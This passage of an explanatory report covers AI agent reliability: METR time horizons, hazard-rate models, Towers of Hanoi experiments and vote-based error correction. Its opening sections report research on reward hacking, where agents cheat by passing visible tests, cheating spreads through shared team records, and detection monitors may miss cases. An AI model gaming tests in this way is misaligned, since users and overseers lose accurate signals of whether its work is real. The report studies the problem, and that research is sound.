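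Figures of this kind are also uncertain because some cheating may go undetected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST describes its figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids part of the problem by building opportunities to cheat into the tasks so that a program can reliably identify when an agent takes one.

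None of the theories above predicts the differences between these models. The best-of-n results concern a system that picks among many outputs, whereas Gray Swan counts the runs in which an agent cheated. Gao and colleagues' curves need constants measured against the training score, and outsiders generally know neither that score nor how hard the developer optimised it. Even with the constants, the curves would give average quality, not the share of runs with cheating. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule would need the angle between the training reward and what users in Gray Swan's scenarios want, which nobody has measured.

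There is probably still a connection to training. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A developer with the training records could fairly test whether the theory extends to agents. They would compare the training score with independently checked quality at several points, then see whether a widening gap predicts more cheating afterwards.

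For now, the developer's name is a better guide to a model's rate than any of the formulas, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. It is still a crude guide, because the three Google models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

An agent's circumstances can matter as much as the model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and they learned that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

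Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when they moved to a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A company that tests its agents one at a time and then lets them share their work could therefore greatly underestimate how often they will cheat.

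## Task length and the half-life of AI agents

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses time horizons to relate a task's length to an agent's probability of success. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. The agent's own running time is usually several times shorter. Since people can often estimate how long a job would take a colleague, they could in principle use a horizon to forecast an agent's chance of success before running it.

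### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals in these fields to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

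Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the success rates, plotted against the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Setting the success rate to 80% gives t = h × 4^(−1/β). With β at 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with β at 0.6 it is about a tenth.

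METR's first results, from March 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. They covered 170 tasks and showed that the length of tasks AI models could finish had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

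Horizons this long are hard to measure. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved nearly all of METR's tasks, so few were left that could show where it would start to fail. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in that suite would take a person eight hours or more, and according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, people had been timed on just five of those. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal describes their human times as also being estimates.

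The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's type of curve to METR's published runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted curve implies a horizon of just over an hour at 80%, compared with 11 hours at 50%.

Choices unrelated to the agent can also change its measured horizon considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed its task suite and testing software. METR (2026) later corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones would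 raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

The growth rate is more robust. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend between them. The trend also roughly predicted the horizons of new models. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a leading horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24 hours, with 40 as the 80th percentile. The leading horizon has since reached about a working week, or 40 hours, so the old trend was too low by a factor of about two. That is close for a quantity that grew roughly eightfold in the year, although METR changed its tasks in between.

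### A constant hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Hazard is the rate at which an attempt fails at a given point, given that it has not failed yet. Suppose the hazard is the same in every minute of human working time. Success then falls exponentially with length, like the number of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

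success rate = 0.5^(t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. This would happen if a task consisted of many small parts, each with an independent chance of failure, and the agent could not recover from any failure. Experiments on long chains of simple steps can test that mechanism more directly than METR's tasks can.

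The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate p. Setting 0.5^(t/h) equal to p and solving for t gives

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (0.223/0.693 = 0.32), and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it (0.01005/0.693 = 0.0145). An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

Ord took the constant-hazard model seriously because its exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. But he judged the fit by eye and called for a formal comparison. The human contractors' results looked different. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard would predict about 0.4% at 12 hours, because that is eight half-lives and the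 success rate halves with each one. Ord mistakenly gives 6.25%, so people departed from the model much further than he calculated.

Ord checked the prediction about 80% horizons against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15, well within the noise. For GPT-5, a later model, METR's original figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to the LessWrong user tdko. A constant hazard predicts 44 minutes at 80%. The table extends the comparison to newer models, using Zhao's fitted curves. Zhao's procedure differs from METR's, so the 50% horizons differ somewhat from the official ones.

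| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon with a constant hazard | 80% horizon from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 218 | 70 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 241 | 78 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 | 95 | 52 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 465 | 150 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 | 214 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,029 | 331 | 129 |

Every fitted value is below the prediction, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the prediction is three times the fitted value. Each estimate is noisy, but chance alone would not put all of them below the prediction, so the half-life rule is too optimistic for someone who needs 80% reliability.

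### Declining hazard, and why 99% remains unknown

Hamilton (2026) replaced the exponential curve with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when things fail:

success rate = e^(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the time scale, and κ sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, rises when κ is above 1, as in ageing, and falls when κ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord puts most of them around 0.6 and the human value at about 0.37.

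Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis because he found the consistency of the estimates across models persuasive. Hamilton's curves predict lower success rates than the half-life rule on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and higher rates on longer tasks.

New models have been hard to predict with these curves too. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon, so Ord was "quite sure" that its κ would be closer to the human value. But Hamilton estimated that its κ was about the same as for other agents.

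The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the table compares a constant-hazard curve, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, and a logistic curve with the same 80% horizon as the Weibull.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 13 min | 9 min | 6% |
| Weibull | 1 h 31 min | 31 seconds | 20% |
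| Logistic | 1 h 31 min | 69 seconds | 27% |

The Weibull and logistic curves agree exactly at 50% and 80% but differ by a factor of two at 99%. In Hamilton's fits to real data, the gap was a factor of 20. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, while Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because it was more plausible in advance. The data could not determine which curve was right.

More testing could help, but METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be well under 1%. If faulty tasks capped every model's score at 98%, every measured 99% horizon would be zero.

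### One curve, three kinds of hazard

A footnote in Ord's original paper undermines both the constant-hazard and the declining-hazard readings. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and averaging over them makes the hazard seem to fall even if it is constant within every task.

Suppose that at every task length, half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours.

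| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 93% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 87% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 76% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 57% | 29% |

If the hazard were constant, a 72% success rate at one hour would fall to 7% at eight. The average declines more slowly because nearly all the successes at longer lengths are on easy tasks. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that an agent's hazard falls as it works, although this doesn't happen for any agent in the example.

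Zhao worked out exactly how much METR's curve leaves open. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty Z, and the success rate on it is

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^w).

The exponent w describes how the hazard changes within a task. The hazard falls if w is below 1, stays constant if w equals 1 and rises if w is above 1. Zhao proved that, if task difficulties vary in the right way, a logistic curve with steepness β can come from any w of at least β, and a Weibull curve with shape κ from any w of at least κ. Hamilton's values of about 0.6 therefore show only that w is at least 0.6, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising.

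β was below 1 for nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data, so their curves are compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these three explanations, since they give identical curves. A β above 1 is compatible only with a rising hazard. On the older task suite, the estimates for o3 and GPT-5 were just above 1 (1.07 and 1.11), but Zhao gives no confidence intervals for them.

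### What a second run can identify

Running the same task twice provides the missing information, as long as Zhao's model holds. If the two runs are independent, both succeed with probability

p² = e^(−2Z(t/s)^w).

The 2 in the exponent has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/w) times longer, so two runs both succeed on tasks of length t exactly as often as a single run succeeds on tasks of length 2^(1/w) × t. Comparing the two success curves gives w.

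The following figures are for a curve with β at 0.8 and tasks exactly at the 50% horizon.

| Hazard within tasks | w | One run succeeds | Both runs succeed | Length at which one run does as well as both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% | 2.4 × t |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% | 2 × t |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% | 1.4 × t |

If the hazard rises during a task, the success rate on tasks of equal difficulty drops steeply as they get longer. The overall curve can then be gradual only if tasks vary widely in difficulty, in which case two runs of the same task tend to both succeed or both fail. This can be measured by plotting pass^2, the probability that both runs succeed, against task length.

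METR had already published repeated runs, so Zhao could apply the method. The main analyses showed no clearly falling hazard for any model. On the older task suite, all five leading models appeared to have a rising hazard. For GPT-5, w was about 3.3, with an interval from roughly 2 to 8.

The evidence for a rising hazard is less solid than it looks. Runs launched together may agree because they share a fault in the testing system, so Zhao repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. Only five leading models had enough such pairs on the newer suite, and three of them still showed a rising hazard. When Zhao kept only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models clearly showed one. The safest conclusion is that Hamilton's declining hazard was never shown to occur within a task.

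### The same steps in a longer task

Even a perfect estimate of w describes how the hazard changes during a task only if we also assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of two-hour tasks. Two patterns could produce the 60%. The first hour of a two-hour task might still go well 90% of the time and the second only two-thirds of the time, so the hazard rises during the task. Or being part of a longer task might make both hours harder, so that each goes well about 77% of the time and the hazard is constant.

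METR records only whether the agent finished the task, and never runs the same task at two lengths. Zhao proved that we can almost never tell from such data whether the assumption is false. If an agent's success rate on each task would fall as the task got longer, some model that satisfies the assumption fits the results perfectly. No statistical method can solve this problem, so to test the assumption, an experiment has to record whether the work is still correct at a fixed point during the task.

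Zhao ran four such experiments. Each problem has a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model multiplies the current value by the next number in the first list, then adds the next number in the second. For example, starting from 3, multiplying by 2 and adding 1 gives 7. The short version of each problem is the first half of the long one, so the shared steps have the same correct answers. Zhao wrote down the design and main analysis before each experiment but did not deposit them in an outside registry.

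Each experiment used 100 new problems, and the model attempted each one eight times at each length. In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended at step 24. When the problem continued to step 48, it got those same steps right in 573 of 800 runs. The table gives the drop in accuracy on the shared steps for all four experiments. The second experiment tested two settings for the randomness of the model's output.

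| Experiment | Steps | Drop on shared steps (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Qwen3-8B, high randomness | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| 2: Qwen3-8B, high randomness | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| 2: Qwen3-8B, recommended setting | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| 3: Qwen3-8B, recommended setting | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| 4: gpt-oss-20b, recommended setting | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

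The assumption failed every time. In the second experiment, with the recommended setting, Qwen3-8B was almost unaffected on the first 18 steps, and most of the harm came in steps 19 to 24. Its failure rate on those steps was 1.8% when they were the last steps of the problem and 13.4% when the problem continued.

In a longer problem, the model has to output more values and its input contains longer lists. To separate these two effects, Zhao added versions with an instruction to output only the first half of the values, using either short or long lists. For Qwen3-8B, longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, and asking for more values lowered it by a further 1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. The total drop was only 9.5 points because the added instruction seemed to help slightly. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for 16.9 points of the 31.5-point drop, and asking for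 more values accounted for 11.4. Part of that 11.4-point drop came from runs that gave no readable answer, but asking for more values still lowered accuracy when Zhao excluded those runs.

When the model needs only the first 24 values, the second half of each list is a distractor. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the input, far fewer than researchers usually test when looking for harm from long inputs. The model also wrote about 40% more text with the longer lists, so the experiment can't show whether the model lost its place in the list or made mistakes in the longer reasoning.

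The hazard did rise within at least some of these problems. When Zhao compared the first and second halves of the same runs, failures accumulated faster in the second half. But estimates that used only final results exaggerated the rise. In the second experiment, with the recommended setting, comparing problems of different lengths gave a w of 7.45, while following the runs gave 4.20. Zhao's estimates for METR's models could be too high for the same reason.

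When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, with the correct value at step 24, its failure rate also returned to the level of a short problem. A developer could therefore split a long job into parts, but would need a way to check the result of each part before starting the next.

These results come from two small models doing one kind of arithmetic without tools, so they can't show how badly METR's own tasks violate the assumption. A software job that takes a week may begin with a larger codebase and longer instructions than one that takes an hour, which would have much the same effect as Zhao's longer lists, or it may begin with the same few files and grow from there. Benchmark designers could find out with little extra work by recording whether each run is still on track at a fixed checkpoint and running some tasks at two lengths.

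### Using a horizon to judge a new task

A horizon is most dependable for forecasting the average success rate over many tasks like METR's, at lengths near the horizon. Even there, human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's fixed curve with a flexible one, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with length outside that range. For a user, a 20-minute task may therefore be no riskier than a 5-minute one. It also follows that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

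It also matters whose time the user estimates. METR's contractors start without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. An engineer who has worked on the same code for years may finish a task in one hour that would take a contractor three, and the agent's chance of success is then that of a three-hour task. Work that splits into independent pieces doesn't count as one long task, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks.

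The measured horizon can be badly wrong for other kinds of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are self-contained and precisely described, and agents did worse on messier ones. They also did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result rather than scoring it automatically. The November update found the same weakness in newer models, and Faisal reports that none met the required standard on work that depended on judgement.

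A horizon also doesn't reliably predict whether an agent will succeed at a particular task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian examined all of METR's data and found that a model's runs of the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

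A trial run can therefore be far more informative than the horizon. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. Before any attempt, its chance of success on a random task of this length is 50%. A second attempt at the same task has an 83% chance of success if the first succeeded, and 17% if it failed. Zhao's curves for GPT-5 give a similar figure of 87% after a success. A trial run only helps if the user can tell whether it worked and the task can safely fail.

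Users should expect a shorter horizon if every attempt has to succeed. Zhao cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who used METR's data to find the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. On average, it was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of a given length had the same chance of success, a model would need to succeed on 84% of single runs for four runs to all succeed half the time. Most of the newer models would reach that rate only on tasks less than a quarter as long as their 50% horizon. The actual reduction is smaller because failures are concentrated on certain tasks, which can't be identified from the time they take humans alone.

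## Towers of Hanoi and other long chains of simple steps

METR's tasks vary in much more than length, which makes it hard to see how errors add up from one step to the next. Puzzles and sums that repeat nearly the same simple step many times make this easier to see.

The simplest theory is that a model that gets each step right with probability p gets all n steps right with probability p^n. The length at which its success rate falls to s is then

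n = ln s / ln p.

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps it has an even chance of finishing from 69 to 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a gain too small to notice on a test of short questions can therefore let a model finish much longer tasks.

The formula is the constant-hazard model with length measured in steps instead of minutes, so it assumes equally hard steps, independent errors and no correction of mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline, because the true success rate can be very different when agents recover from errors or when errors depend on each other.

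### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the last peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for d disks takes 2^d − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A simple rule gives every move, so adding disks makes the work longer without making each step much harder.

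In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The models had to list every move without using tools, and a program checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time, but the models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

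A small, constant error rate per move can cause a steep fall like this. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so squares the success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which implies 99.3% accuracy per move under the simple formula. At that accuracy, the formula gives the following success rates for other puzzle sizes.

| Disks | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
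| Moves | 31 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Success rate from the formula | 81% | 43% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |

Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at nine disks. They ran about 25 attempts at each puzzle size, so a true success rate of 3% would often produce no successes.

Other details don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth move with twelve. If its accuracy per move were the same for every size, the first wrong move would tend to come at about the same point. In River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together, it went wrong after about four moves. The number of moves a model gets right in one puzzle is therefore a poor predictor of how many it will get right in another.

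*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the experiment's design caused the collapse. One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. At ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit fits the full list of moves for 12 disks but not 13. The objection holds for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those with more than 12 disks. But it can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit.

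Lawsen also cites a model output that cut the list short, with a note that this was to avoid a long answer. Such truncation may account for some failures, but many lists contained wrong moves early. The first error typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 moves with ten.

The objection to River Crossing is correct. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, so the models were marked wrong for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues now use only the smaller versions. Their finding still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

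Finally, in a small trial, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were right. The models evidently knew the method, which weakens the claim that their reasoning had collapsed. But writing a short program is a short task, so the test doesn't show that they could carry out 32,767 moves one by one. The critics were right about the impossible puzzles and the interpretation, but the models did fail to carry out long lists of moves. Someone who only needs the moves can ask for the program instead.

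### A curve with two adjustable numbers

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the simple formula, which assumes a constant error rate, on eight repetitive tasks, including Towers of Hanoi, addition and list reversal. They used three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts, and found that it fitted badly.

They propose that small errors in the attention mechanism build up with length until they push the model to a wrong token. Their curve has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, accuracy on a task of length c is

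1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

Suppose this curve and the simple formula both give 50% at 100 steps. At 50 steps, the formula gives 71% and the curve gives 94%. At 200 steps, the formula gives 25% and the curve gives 16%. The curve stays high for longer and then drops faster, so tests on short chains look more reassuring than they should.

The curve fitted most of the results well, including those for Hanoi when the prompt gave the method. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. The curve did fit once the prompt forced the model to use one method, so Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. Both r and q change with the model and the prompt, so a developer has to measure accuracy at several lengths before using the curve to forecast.

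### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The input includes a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without reasoning before each answer, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. A turn counts as correct if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake does not automatically count again.

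To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in their history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect in this case. But all of these models, including the larger ones, became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose.

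The versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern, or they may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that don't reason first, but telling them to check their work helped only partly.

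Reasoning also let models complete much longer chains within a single answer. GPT-5 could process 2,176 words at once with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These models are now old. The result also may not carry over to tasks in which each step depends on the one before, because a model can add numbers in any order.

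If one error makes later errors more likely, that can't reduce the number of flawless runs, because a flawless run has no errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. If those rates held throughout, 4.3% of 100-step runs would be flawless. Raising the average per-step accuracy to the 100th power instead gives 3.5%, which is slightly too low because the average includes the extra errors in runs that have already gone wrong.

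The effect matters more when mistakes can be repaired. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent's work as clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten before they do lasting damage. Its failure rate is then roughly 0.1% per step, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to nearly 700. An agent that repeats its errors gets little of this benefit.

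The paper cites evidence that real agents often behave this way. In one benchmark, an unusual tool call was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next call would be unusual too. In a separate set of 2,518 runs, agents rarely caught their own errors. Hard tasks may partly explain these patterns, because they cause both the first error and the next.

A model can also fail to keep track of its progress separately from failing at the steps themselves. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models from the same Qwen3 family write down and reread a counter at every step. Inserted blocks of text hurt the counter far more than the processing within each step. Testing only single steps could miss this problem.

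### Small models on long chains of logic

Small models appear much more reliable in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026). Each problem lists rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", and the model must say whether the last item is true when the first one is. Sixteen open-weight (downloadable) models attempted chains of up to 128 rules, with 20 problems at each length. Most were nearly perfect at every length. Taken at face value, 20 correct answers out of 20 at 128 rules would put accuracy per step above 99.8%, with 95% confidence.

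But the correct answer to every one of these problems was "True", so a model could score 100% without following the chain. In another part of the test, one statement contradicted the chain and the expected answer was "Indeterminate". Models without extended reasoning scored almost zero there, as they would if they always answered "True". The prompt never told them to use "Indeterminate" for contradictions, so the low score is also hard to interpret. The benchmark shows that a longer list of rules need not lower the score, but it is weak evidence that small models can carry out 128 dependent steps.

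### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They called the model separately for each move, giving it the general method, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and it never saw a long history or its earlier mistakes. In Zhao's experiments, too, a fresh start from a correct position restored accuracy.

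A fresh start alone isn't enough, because a model with 99% accuracy would still make about 10,000 errors in a million moves. The system therefore asks for each move repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other.

With only two possible answers, the chance that the right one wins has a simple formula. Let each vote be right with probability p. If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, it has received j + k right ones, and any such sequence has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(j+k) × p^j. The first probability divided by the second is (p/(1 − p))^k. This ratio is the same for every pair of sequences, so it is also the overall odds that the right answer wins. Converting the odds to a probability gives

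chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising the chance that a single step is right to the power of the number of steps gives the chance that the whole chain is right. The table gives the results for 1,048,575 steps.

| Required lead k | 99% of votes right | 99.9% of votes right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
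| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

At 99% accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer but adds only about one vote per step. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of eight, even a model that is wrong one time in ten would have a 98% chance of finishing the task.

Meyerson and colleagues also used the formula to make a forecast before running the full puzzle. They measured error rates on a random sample of steps, chose GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap model without extended reasoning, and calculated that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of success. In the full run, all 1,048,575 moves were right. One success can't confirm the 95% figure, since a method that works half the time could also succeed once. The individual steps are better evidence, because the number still undecided fell exponentially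 after the first three rounds of voting, as the theory predicts.

The errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the entire puzzle. This happened much more often when the system accepted every answer. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The system therefore discarded badly formatted answers and those over 750 tokens, which reduced the number of shared errors, although one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

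### Von Neumann's noise threshold

The idea of building a reliable system from unreliable parts is much older than language models. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to electrical circuits and networks of idealised nerve cells in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a series of lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" instead of an accident.

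His basic device is a majority gate, a part that takes three copies of a signal and outputs the value that at least two of them share. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The gate itself also gives the opposite of the correct majority with probability ε, so the error rate of its output is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

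If ε is 0.5% and each copy is wrong 2% of the time, the output is wrong only 0.6% of the time, and further votes keep the error rate close to 0.5%. If ε is 20%, repeated votes raise the error rate from 2% to 20%, then 26%, then 30%, until the output is no better than a coin toss. The threshold between these two outcomes is an ε of one sixth.

Von Neumann's full construction tolerates less noise because a circuit also has to compute, and each part that computes can pass on an error from any of its inputs. According to *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018), he proved that reliable computation is possible when majority gates fail independently with a probability of up to 0.73%. Below such a threshold, a larger circuit can still work but needs more redundant gates. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes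 the number of extra gates as modest.

Other theorems show when no circuit design can be reliable. Sun (2025) explains one by Evans and Schulman in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*. It implies that in circuits built from three-input gates, once each gate's error rate reaches about 21%, a result that depends on many inputs can be little better than a guess.

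Meyerson and colleagues' system tolerates much more noise than von Neumann's because it counts votes with ordinary software, which almost never miscounts. With two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than the wrong one. The theory therefore predicts a breaking point. If fewer than half of the votes on any step are right, voting will probably fail there, and requiring a larger lead will make failure more likely.

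### Steps that most votes get wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one gap. Solving it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than Hanoi with 20 disks. They gave the models the method, made a separate call for each move and required a lead of three votes. GPT-5.2 made 50 attempts at each size.

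| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
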